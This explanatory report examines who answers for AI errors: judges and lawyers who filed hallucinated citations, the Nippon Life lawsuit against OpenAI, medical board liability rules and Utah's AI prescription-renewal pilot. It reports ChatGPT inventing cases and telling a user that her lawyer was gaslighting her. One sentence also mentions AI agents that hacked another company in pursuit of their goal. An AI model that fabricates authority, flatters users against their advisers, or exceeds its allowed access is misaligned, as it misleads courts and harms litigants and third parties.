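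Bruce Green, an ethics scholar at Fordham, told Law360 that issuing an opinion with nonexistent decisions falls short of the competence and diligence that the judges' code of conduct requires. But he thought it "highly unlikely" that Wingate or Neals would be penalized for a single instance, and he considered public embarrassment enough. The Fifth Circuit later found the invented case in Wingate's corrected order, which weakens the argument that embarrassment is enough.

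By late November 2026, no American judge appears to have faced formal discipline over AI. State judges are at greater risk of it because many states have a commission that investigates them. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes a bill, backed by State Senator Michelle Hinchey, that would treat "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would consider how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. The bill would not ban judges from using AI. Hinchey plans to push for its passage in the 2027 session.

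Spain's judicial council went further in May 2026, opening a disciplinary case against a magistrate who had drafted a ruling with ChatGPT and forgotten to delete his own questions, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). Spanish rules prohibit judicial decisions made without human supervision, so the council's decision may depend on how much of the reasoning was the magistrate's own.

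### What federal judges are told, and what they do

The Administrative Office sent interim guidance on AI to the whole federal judiciary on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The courts declined to release the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley. Under the guidance, judges and staff should independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and they remain accountable for work done with its help. They should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and should take extreme care with novel legal questions. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but are not required to.

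These recommendations carry no penalty. The Administrative Office called them temporary, pending a permanent policy, but does not seem to have published one since. Formal rules for judges' chambers were still only a possibility when Robinson wrote about the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2026.

A Northwestern University survey gives some idea of how many judges the guidance affects. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that the researchers drew a random sample of 502 federal judges, from bankruptcy courts to appeals courts, and received 112 replies in December 2025. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use. Of the respondents, 45.5% said their court administration had offered no AI training.

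The random sample is a strength, but more than three-quarters of the judges did not answer, and the 61.6% represents about 69 people. If judges who use AI were more likely to reply, the true share is lower. It would be about 14% if none of the judges who did not answer used it. The true share could also be higher, because judges may not know what their staff do. Neals, for example, would presumably have said that his chambers did not use AI.

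### How an invented case reached a court order

Wingate and Neals could trace their errors to their own staff. But in *Torres v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog, two invented cases came from one side's lawyer, passed through the other side's lawyer, and ended up in an order signed by a court commissioner.

Joan Torres Campos wanted to share custody of the dog and visit her. His former partner's lawyer, Roxanne Chung Bonar, refused in a letter that cited two nonexistent cases, and his lawyer replied without questioning them. One of the cases, *Marriage of Twigg*, also appeared in a Reddit article about pet custody that his former partner attached to her declaration. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* quotes the appeals court's finding that Bonar later gave a decision date for *Twigg* and additional volume and page references that were not in the article.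 She never explained where they came from.

The commissioner denied Torres's request. Courts often have one party's lawyer draft such a ruling, and Torres's lawyer drafted this one, citing both invented cases as real. The commissioner signed it. Torres then appealed, arguing that the court had relied on fictitious law.

In March 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed that this was an error but upheld the order. It held that Torres had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had submitted the order and never warned the commissioner. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but said doing so would excuse the lawyer's failure to verify the citations. They ordered Bonar to pay $5,000 for repeatedly and knowingly citing fictitious authorities and reported her to the State Bar, according to Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries*. They also warned judges to verify authorities before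 signing. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the commissioner had by then become a Superior Court judge.

Forfeiture stops a party from submitting an order and then attacking it on appeal. It is hard on Torres, though, because his lawyer's carelessness lost him the argument, and the commissioner had a duty to get the law right whatever the lawyers submitted.

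James Mixon, a managing attorney in a different district of the Court of Appeal, calls the process "citation laundering" because each legal document that repeats an invented case makes it look more legitimate to the next reader (Mixon, 2026). In the case of the suspended Georgia prosecutor, fictitious citations also appeared in a trial court's order denying a murder defendant a new trial (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

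Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge who was helping a federal court in California, found a brief's authorities persuasive and almost put them into an order. He caught the problem by looking up the cases, some of which he could not find. The law firms responsible had to pay $31,100, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025).

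### Should opponents have to check?

Torres's lawyer had put the invented cases into his own side's document. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the winning lawyers' failure to notice their opponent's fakes cost them money. The opponent, a former employee's lawyer, had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. WisBlawg (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and found the appeal frivolous, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees. The winning lawyers had not reported the fakes and seem to have learned of them only from the court.

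Judges elsewhere have since criticised lawyers for the same lapse. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court said that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of the cases their opponents rely on, although it did not sanction the lawyer who had failed to do so. April Dawson, a law professor, supports this view in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. The check adds little work, because a lawyer who represents her client properly should already be reading the other side's cases to answer them, and will discover any that do not exist.

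Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the same magazine that punishing lawyers whose own papers are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". Rule 11 covers what a lawyer files or argues, not what an opponent does. A duty to check an opponent's filings also makes one client pay to find the other side's fabrications, and many people without lawyers could not do the checking. In *Noland*, refusing the fees saved money for the side that had filed the fakes. The winning side had paid lawyers to answer a frivolous appeal, so a reduced award would have been fairer than none.

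Lawyers' duty to report fakes they find is easier to justify than a duty to search for them. Courts can encourage the search by making the filer pay the lawyers who uncover the fakes, as one New York judge did. Opposing lawyers are well placed to search because, unlike co-signers, they gain from exposing an error. Overstock's lawyers found the errors in *Lexos*, and lawyers for the losing sides found those in Wingate's and Neals's rulings. But this incentive is not always enough. Torres's lawyer also stood to gain and missed both invented cases.

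## People without lawyers, and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Jeffrey Kotchka represented himself before the Arizona Court of Appeals in a dispute over his late mother's estate, and his brief cited two invented cases. He could be penalised only by a court sanction, because he had no law licence to lose and no client who could sue him for malpractice.

### What Kotchka filed and what he admitted

Kotchka wanted to overturn a ruling that put his sister, Kim Dineen, in charge of the estate. His brief cited eight authorities. In *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, Furuya (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that six of the eight citations were deficient. Two of the cases were invented, and Kotchka had also cited wrong pages, misstated rules and facts, and relied on cases that did not support his points.

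The judges ordered him to explain himself under oath. He blamed AI for the errors and admitted he had done nothing to verify the citations. He had not used a law library, asked a professional for help or read the free guides on the court's website. According to *AZ Court of Appeals* (Small, 2026), one of those guides warns about AI tools.

An Arizona statute makes a party pay the other side's legal fees if a claim is groundless and not made in good faith. Kotchka said the errors were unintentional and that he was not a trained lawyer. But Arizona's courts had already held that a person indifferent to whether a claim has any basis may lack good faith, even without wanting to harass anyone. Furuya found that Kotchka had shown such indifference by failing to check anything.

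That reasoning applies less strongly to the original brief than to what Kotchka did next. Someone who has never heard of hallucinations may wrongly trust the AI and not check its output, and Furuya accepted that people without lawyers may not know of the risk. But Kotchka knew about the errors once Dineen's lawyers pointed them out in their reply, and he neither corrected the brief nor offered to drop the appeal, even after the hearing.

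The court ordered him to pay the part of Dineen's legal fees that the false citations had caused, plus her court costs. It could have fined him or held him in contempt. Arizona holds people without lawyers to the same rules as lawyers, so his lack of training affected only the penalty. He also lost the appeal, because his brief had no legal support once the judges struck the false citations, and they treated his arguments as waived. A month earlier, in *Ngaruiya v. Gill* (Jacobs, 2026), the same three judges had rejected a woman's appeal over the foreclosure of her home, partly because of fabricated citations.

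### How many of the recorded cases involve people without lawyers

People who represented themselves accounted for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026, by Vaquill AI's count. The share had barely changed since June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60%. These figures don't show whether people without lawyers make the error more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes.

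Many people without lawyers probably use AI to write their court filings. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings contained writing flagged as AI-generated. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. Both figures are rough because detecting AI writing is error-prone.

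Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the same database for Stanford, blames the tools more than the people using them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she calls it a scandal that free and low-cost AI has failed so many people who cannot afford a lawyer. If she is right, perhaps the companies that make these tools should pay for some of the harm.

### What Nippon Life alleges

A case now in federal court in Chicago tests this. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in March 2026 over court papers that someone else had written with ChatGPT. The account below relies on the allegations in Nippon Life (2026), which no court has tested against OpenAI.

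Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

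A judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that Dela Torre merely had second thoughts. In March, Dela Torre added Nippon to a second lawsuit. Nippon says she filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the first case, and dozens more papers in the second. It puts its costs at about $300,000.

One of those papers cited an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, with a volume and page number that belong to other cases. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, ChatGPT summarised the case and gave the same false reference. But most of the alleged harm came from the number of filings and from reopening a settled claim, which would have cost Nippon money even if every citation had been correct.

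Nippon wants its $300,000 back, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that stops OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

### OpenAI's defence

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had every right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT.

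| Nippon's claim | What Nippon argues | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement from Dela Torre's chats and induced her to break it | ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent this claim requires |
| Abuse of process | ChatGPT helped her use the courts to harass Nippon | ChatGPT cannot knowingly help with abuse, and her arguments were a matter for the judge in her own cases |
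| Unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence | ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law |

Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitors its users' chats. This only weakly supports the first claim, because automated monitoring does not mean that anyone at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement. Kalish reports that Nippon also cites OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That description makes it harder for OpenAI to call its models mere word predictors, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT or OpenAI knew about the settlement.

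Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are compatible, since a law textbook is also useful but cannot give legal advice. Unlike a textbook, though, ChatGPT can draft a motion for a particular user, and Illinois courts have long treated preparing court papers for others as practising law. The licensing claim therefore looks like Nippon's strongest, but Nippon brought it under a mid-1800s statute about unlicensed persons. Kalish thinks the obvious choice was a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services.

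The motion to dismiss was still pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

### Why it is hard to make a toolmaker pay

OpenAI points out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. That agreement could defeat a claim by a user such as Kotchka, but Nippon never agreed to it. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, nine months after Dela Torre's first motion.

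The user's choices are a bigger obstacle to Nippon's lawsuit. OpenAI argues that Nippon should blame people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, then turned to ChatGPT four days later. ChatGPT can hardly have given her the idea, though it may have persuaded her to ignore her lawyer's advice.

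Nippon has a better causation argument about the number of papers Dela Torre filed. She had no legal training and reported ailments in her hands and elbows, so she probably could not have written so many unaided. Nippon would still have to separate the cost of papers she would have filed anyway from the cost of those she could not have filed without ChatGPT.

Product liability would avoid the dispute over what ChatGPT knew, because it usually requires a defect that caused harm, but not knowledge or intent. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that the case is really about ChatGPT's design. Nippon did not plead product liability, although it later drew on the doctrine when it answered OpenAI's motion.

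It is also unclear whether text from a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case brought by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the design of its app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. An invented citation could be treated either way, because the false text is expression but the decision to show it without looking it up is part of the design.

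Even if ChatGPT is a product, Illinois law generally does not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and Nippon lost only money. A Florida pastor who has sued OpenAI in California would not face that barrier because he alleges a physical injury. He says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

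### *Walters v. OpenAI*: a decided case

One American court has decided a claim over ChatGPT's false output. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation in a Georgia state court. In an early brief, OpenAI stressed that it had been open about its technology's limitations.

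The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered a loss. The journalist had quickly established that the story was false and never published it. OpenAI won partly because the journalist checked the output, so the ruling would help it less in a case where a user believed the output and acted on it.

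### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a general answer to such disputes in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should try to keep the total cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible. If the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party will take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm. In theory the parties could bargain over who takes the precautions, but Nippon could not have negotiated with OpenAI over what ChatGPT would draft for Dela Torre.

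How well AI models catch errors in legal briefs depends on the kind of error. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted five kinds in excerpts from briefs and had AI models look for them. The table shows how many errors GPT-5 caught when it could search the web and legal databases, though GPT-5 is now an old model.

| Error | Share caught by GPT-5 | What a person needs to check it |
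|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | A case database |
| The citation belongs to a different case | 97.1% | A case database |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% | The opinion, and enough skill to understand it |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% | The opinion |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | Official page numbers, which free databases often lack |

Kotchka had eight citations to check, and searching for the case names might have taken him half an hour, a small burden compared with his sister's legal fees. But many users don't know that they need to check. Free databases are also incomplete, so a failed search does not prove that a case is fake. Recognizing that a real case has been misdescribed takes legal skill, and users often turn to ChatGPT because they lack it.

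Users are better placed than OpenAI to prevent the main kind of harm Nippon alleges. Dela Torre knew that she had signed a settlement and that her lawyer considered the case closed. She, not ChatGPT, decided what to file.

A law firm has trained staff and usually a paid database, so it can check citations more easily than Kotchka could. It also chooses the tool and can stop an unchecked brief from being filed. Oregon's Court of Appeals has set penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. ComplexDiscovery suggests that firms calculate the penalty as if every citation in a draft were false and compare it with the cost of checking.

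That exaggerates the firm's risk. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its legal citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain about 1.3 false ones, and the expected penalty would be roughly $660 if the court caught them all. Checking all 20 could cost the firm more than that. But under Calabresi's argument, everyone's losses count, including the time opponents and judges spend looking for cases that do not exist, so the firm should check.

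The case for blaming a business is even stronger when it puts a chatbot in front of customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada wrote the refund policy, so it could have checked the answer far more easily than he could.

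As the developer, OpenAI can build a citation check once and run it for every user, including those who have never heard of hallucinations. If errors occurred independently at GPT-5.1's rate, about 42% of briefs with eight citations would contain at least one error. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers build verification into free models, switch to a stronger model for legal questions, or have a weak model decline to answer. When a cited case does not exist, the developer can probably prevent the error most easily. Its advantage is smaller for misdescribed cases, where GPT-5 missed about one in six, and largely disappears when the citations are accurate but the motion is hopeless.

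Broad liability could also make developers refuse all legal questions, which would hurt people who have no lawyer to ask. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that New York legislators were advancing a narrower bill when Nippon sued. It would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. An even narrower rule could make a developer pay only when its tool presents a nonexistent case as real without having looked it up. The user would still be responsible to the court, but could recover some of the penalty from the developer, which could have prevented the error at lower cost than the user.

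## State medical boards: the physician answers for the output

When a doctor relies on an AI tool's wrong reading of a scan, the injured patient can sue her and a state medical board can discipline her. The board has no power over the company that made the tool. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), an association of the roughly 70 boards that license American doctors, based its AI policy on that limit.

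### What the Federation expects of a doctor

In April 2024, delegates from the boards adopted the Federation's AI policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The boards can discipline doctors, but other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, are mainly responsible for regulating medical software. The Federation therefore treats AI like any other medical tool and holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for using it and accountable for any harm.

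Before using an AI tool, a doctor should understand its design, its training data and how reliable its outputs are. Once she chooses to use it, she accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Under the policy, following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A board could therefore fault a physician whose patient recovered, whereas a malpractice claim requires an injury.

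A doctor who rejects a recommendation should write down the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. FSMB adds that the reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. This test is demanding because a doctor may choose between two acceptable treatments simply because the patient prefers one. Doctors must record how they used the tool's output in either case, but FSMB explicitly asks for written reasons only when they disagree with it, so agreeing is slightly less work.

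Nobody can fully trace how some AI models reach their conclusions. The Federation doesn't want to ban these models, so it asks the doctor to give a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. The explanation is more useful than the interpretation, which may be little more than a guess when the model is opaque. To explain her decision, the doctor can always compare the proposed treatment with the patient's condition and accepted practice.

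The Federation expects the risk to patients to rise as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine, and it wants boards to scrutinise the doctor more closely as that risk rises. Boards would therefore pay little attention to a doctor's use of scheduling software, but much more to her use of a system that proposes diagnoses. This makes sense if the doctor has the time and information to overrule the tool. If she doesn't, the policy holds her most responsible for the tools she is least able to control, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

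Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the policy would make physicians "solely liable", as Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*. He wanted shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. "Solely liable" overstates the policy a little. The policy calls physicians ultimately responsible, but it also asks hospitals to train doctors on the tools they buy and to give them performance reports. However, a medical board can't discipline a hospital for ignoring that request, so in practice the boards can enforce the policy only against doctors.

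Regulators also have a reason to want doctors to exercise real judgment. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer, told Payne that Congress saw no need to regulate some decision-support software because the physician still firmly controlled the decision. If doctors approve the software's output without thinking, that justification no longer holds.

### Texas, Illinois and Australia

The Federation has no direct authority over doctors, and each state can adopt, change or ignore the policy.

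Texas has made a narrower version of the Federation's policy binding. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, health care practitioners who use AI to help with a diagnosis or treatment must tell their patients and review the records the AI creates, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They do not have to explain why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, so the law requires less thought than the Federation's policy but is easier to enforce. Illinois went further in one field by prohibiting AI therapy in August 2025, according to a press release cited by AJMC (2026).

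Australia's national regulator, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), works with national boards for each health profession. Ahpra tells practitioners to apply human judgment to any AI output, in almost the same words as the Federation. It adds that official approval of a tool as a medical device does not change this duty, and that anyone who uses AI to write clinical notes must check them. Ahpra's guidance explains how the boards' existing codes of conduct apply to AI. Those codes can serve as evidence of proper practice in disciplinary cases across the country, whereas an American doctor's position depends on what her own state has done.

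### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

Courts judge malpractice by an objective standard of what a reasonable, competent doctor in the same field would have done. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Payne that it matters less whether automation bias or something else led the doctor to her decision.

Suppose an AI tool recommends twice the usual dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice without good reason and the patient is injured, the doctor is probably liable, because a competent doctor would have questioned the dose. She cannot defend herself just by blaming the software. If the tool recommends the usual dose and the patient has a rare reaction to it, the doctor is probably not liable, because other competent doctors would have prescribed the same dose.

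Now suppose the double dose was right for this patient, but the doctor overrode the tool and gave the usual dose. The patient does badly, but the doctor met the accepted standard and will usually be safe. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Cohen concluded in a 2019 *JAMA* article that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, even though AI is most valuable when it correctly recommends something else.

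Radiologists have less protection because they can't point to a usual dose. The law expects them to read the image competently. Competent radiologists miss things, so a missed tumour is not automatically negligence, but a correct alert from an AI tool makes the miss look much worse. Cohen says a doctor's lawyer would not want a jury to hear that the doctor ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient. The standard may shift as more doctors use these tools, until ignoring an alert without a second look counts as negligence in itself.

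### What mock jurors blame doctors for

In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI finding affects blame. They gave more than 1,300 people a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, and varied what the AI tool had found. Participants judged the radiologist more culpable if the AI had detected the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein warned that missing something the AI detected could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants were more lenient if the AI had missed the abnormality too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

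Participants who also learned how often the tool was wrong blamed the radiologist less for disagreeing with it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A made-up example shows why they should. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and a tool flags 18 of them along with 5% of the healthy patients, 49 of its 67 alerts are false. A radiologist who overrides most of these alerts is doing her job well, but a juror who hears only about the one she got wrong can't know that.

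The same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in 2026 about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed the radiologist if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it twice. The patient was no better off with the second reading, so the jurors were giving credit for the effort. That is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to check, but a second reading takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

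In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed after an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual treatment. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the blame. Standard care therefore seems to matter less to ordinary people than it does under the legal rule, and they seem more willing to accept a doctor's reliance on a machine.

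These are judgments about short written cases, but real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. AJMC notes that the 2026 study cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

Even so, the results give reason to doubt that personal responsibility will produce independent checking. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has good reason to go along with an alert that she believes is false. Bernstein's team likewise notes that several biases encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI. In the made-up example, a radiologist could accept every alert without looking at any scan properly. She would send 49 healthy patients for further tests, at some cost and perhaps some risk to them, and few of them would ever sue. Giving jurors the tool's error rates would weaken the incentive to agree with the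 AI, but someone has to measure those rates reliably and the judge has to admit them as evidence.

### Why clinical errors rarely surface

Medical boards seem to be at an early stage with AI. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a talk giving a Federation speaker's personal views, cites a review of public minutes from 63 boards. Since 2023, 24 of the boards had put AI on their agenda, and most were still only learning about it. The activities Sherman picks out include a committee in West Virginia and North Dakota's purchase of an AI tool for its own investigations, but no disciplinary case against a doctor over AI output. There may still have been such cases by August 2026, when he spoke, because boards handle many complaints in private and may record an AI error simply as poor care.

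This is probably because clinical errors are much harder to see than false citations, not because physicians rarely use AI. In an AMA survey that Sherman cites, 81% of physicians reported using it. Unlike a brief, a medical record is private and usually has no opponent looking for mistakes in it. Patients get worse for many reasons, so the harm from a wrong AI suggestion can look like the normal course of a disease. The patient may not know that AI played any part, and even if she complains, the board needs an expert to say whether the care was acceptable.

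Texas's disclosure rule could help boards, since a patient who knows about the AI tool can mention it in a complaint. Radiology is also easier to investigate than most fields, because the image survives and another doctor can reread it.

The first disciplinary cases involving AI may well concern notes rather than diagnoses. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of American boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, according to the FSMB. AI tools now draft many notes from recordings of visits, and the doctor must still make sure they are accurate. If a note describes an examination that never happened, the patient can say so, which makes this error about as close as medicine comes to a hallucinated citation.

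### Utah's prescription pilot

All these rules assume that a doctor decides. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot designed to remove the doctor's decision for some prescriptions. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes controlled substances and changes of treatment.

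The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

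Utah has since approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. This goes further than the earlier renewal pilot, because a renewal continues a treatment that a doctor once chose. In both pilots, doctors gradually do less checking.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
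|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each one in advance, for 250 patients | A doctor approves each one in advance, for 100 patients |
| 2 | A doctor reviews each one afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions afterwards every day, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes a second stage in which the company would check only 10% of cases, which is weaker than the second stage in the contract.

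### Who answers for a renewal

Pharmacies expect a prescriber's name, so a renewal may carry the name of a Doctronic doctor who never saw it. Under the contract, Utah's licensing division will not discipline her for facilitating the renewal "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is close to official approval of a nominal sign-off, since everyone involved knows that her name certifies nothing. A doctor who reviews a renewal in the first stage does more than lend her name, so she can probably still face discipline for a careless approval.

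Doctronic takes over much of the responsibility. The contract makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company. Doctronic has no medical licence to lose, but the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The contract restrains only the licensing division, so a patient might also try to sue the named prescriber. A court would then have to decide whether a prescriber is negligent in allowing their name to be used on a prescription that no doctor has read.

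A licensed pharmacist still sees every renewal, is told that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a doctor. Nothing in the contract relieves pharmacists of their ordinary duties. If the later stages go ahead, the pharmacist may be the last person who can both stop a bad renewal and face discipline for missing it.

### How good the renewals have been

Fierce Healthcare describes results from the first five months, which come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of those and asked for more information on the rest. A second doctor reviewed the doubtful cases and usually agreed with the system's recommendation, which left about two that neither doctor considered appropriate. The system declined to renew the other 28, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about nine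 of them.

Doctronic can therefore report that at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could add approvals but couldn't catch a renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved. Doctors who review mostly sound recommendations may also start to approve them by habit, as may doctors who approve insurance denials. The state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

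The third stage would rely heavily on sampling. If 3% of renewals were inappropriate, 1,000 renewals would include 30 bad ones, and reviewers checking a 10% sample would expect to find three of them. By then the patients might already have the drugs. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to use alone. It also argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse.

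### The dispute over who may prescribe

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires clinical judgment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) states that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The point about doctor approval was a fair answer on safety for the first stage, but the board was also worried about the later stages. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

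Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. But Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 malpractice article, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal rules. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA permission before the pilot began.

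The Federation's 2024 policy is little help with such systems, because it holds the doctor who uses a tool responsible, and here there may be no doctor using it. In 2026 the Federation set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for AI that works with "limited or no direct physician supervision", according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*. Sherman expects the workgroup's report in April 2027. He says that by June 2026 Delaware, Kansas and Texas had joined Utah in passing laws that allow such healthcare trials, and seven more states were considering them.

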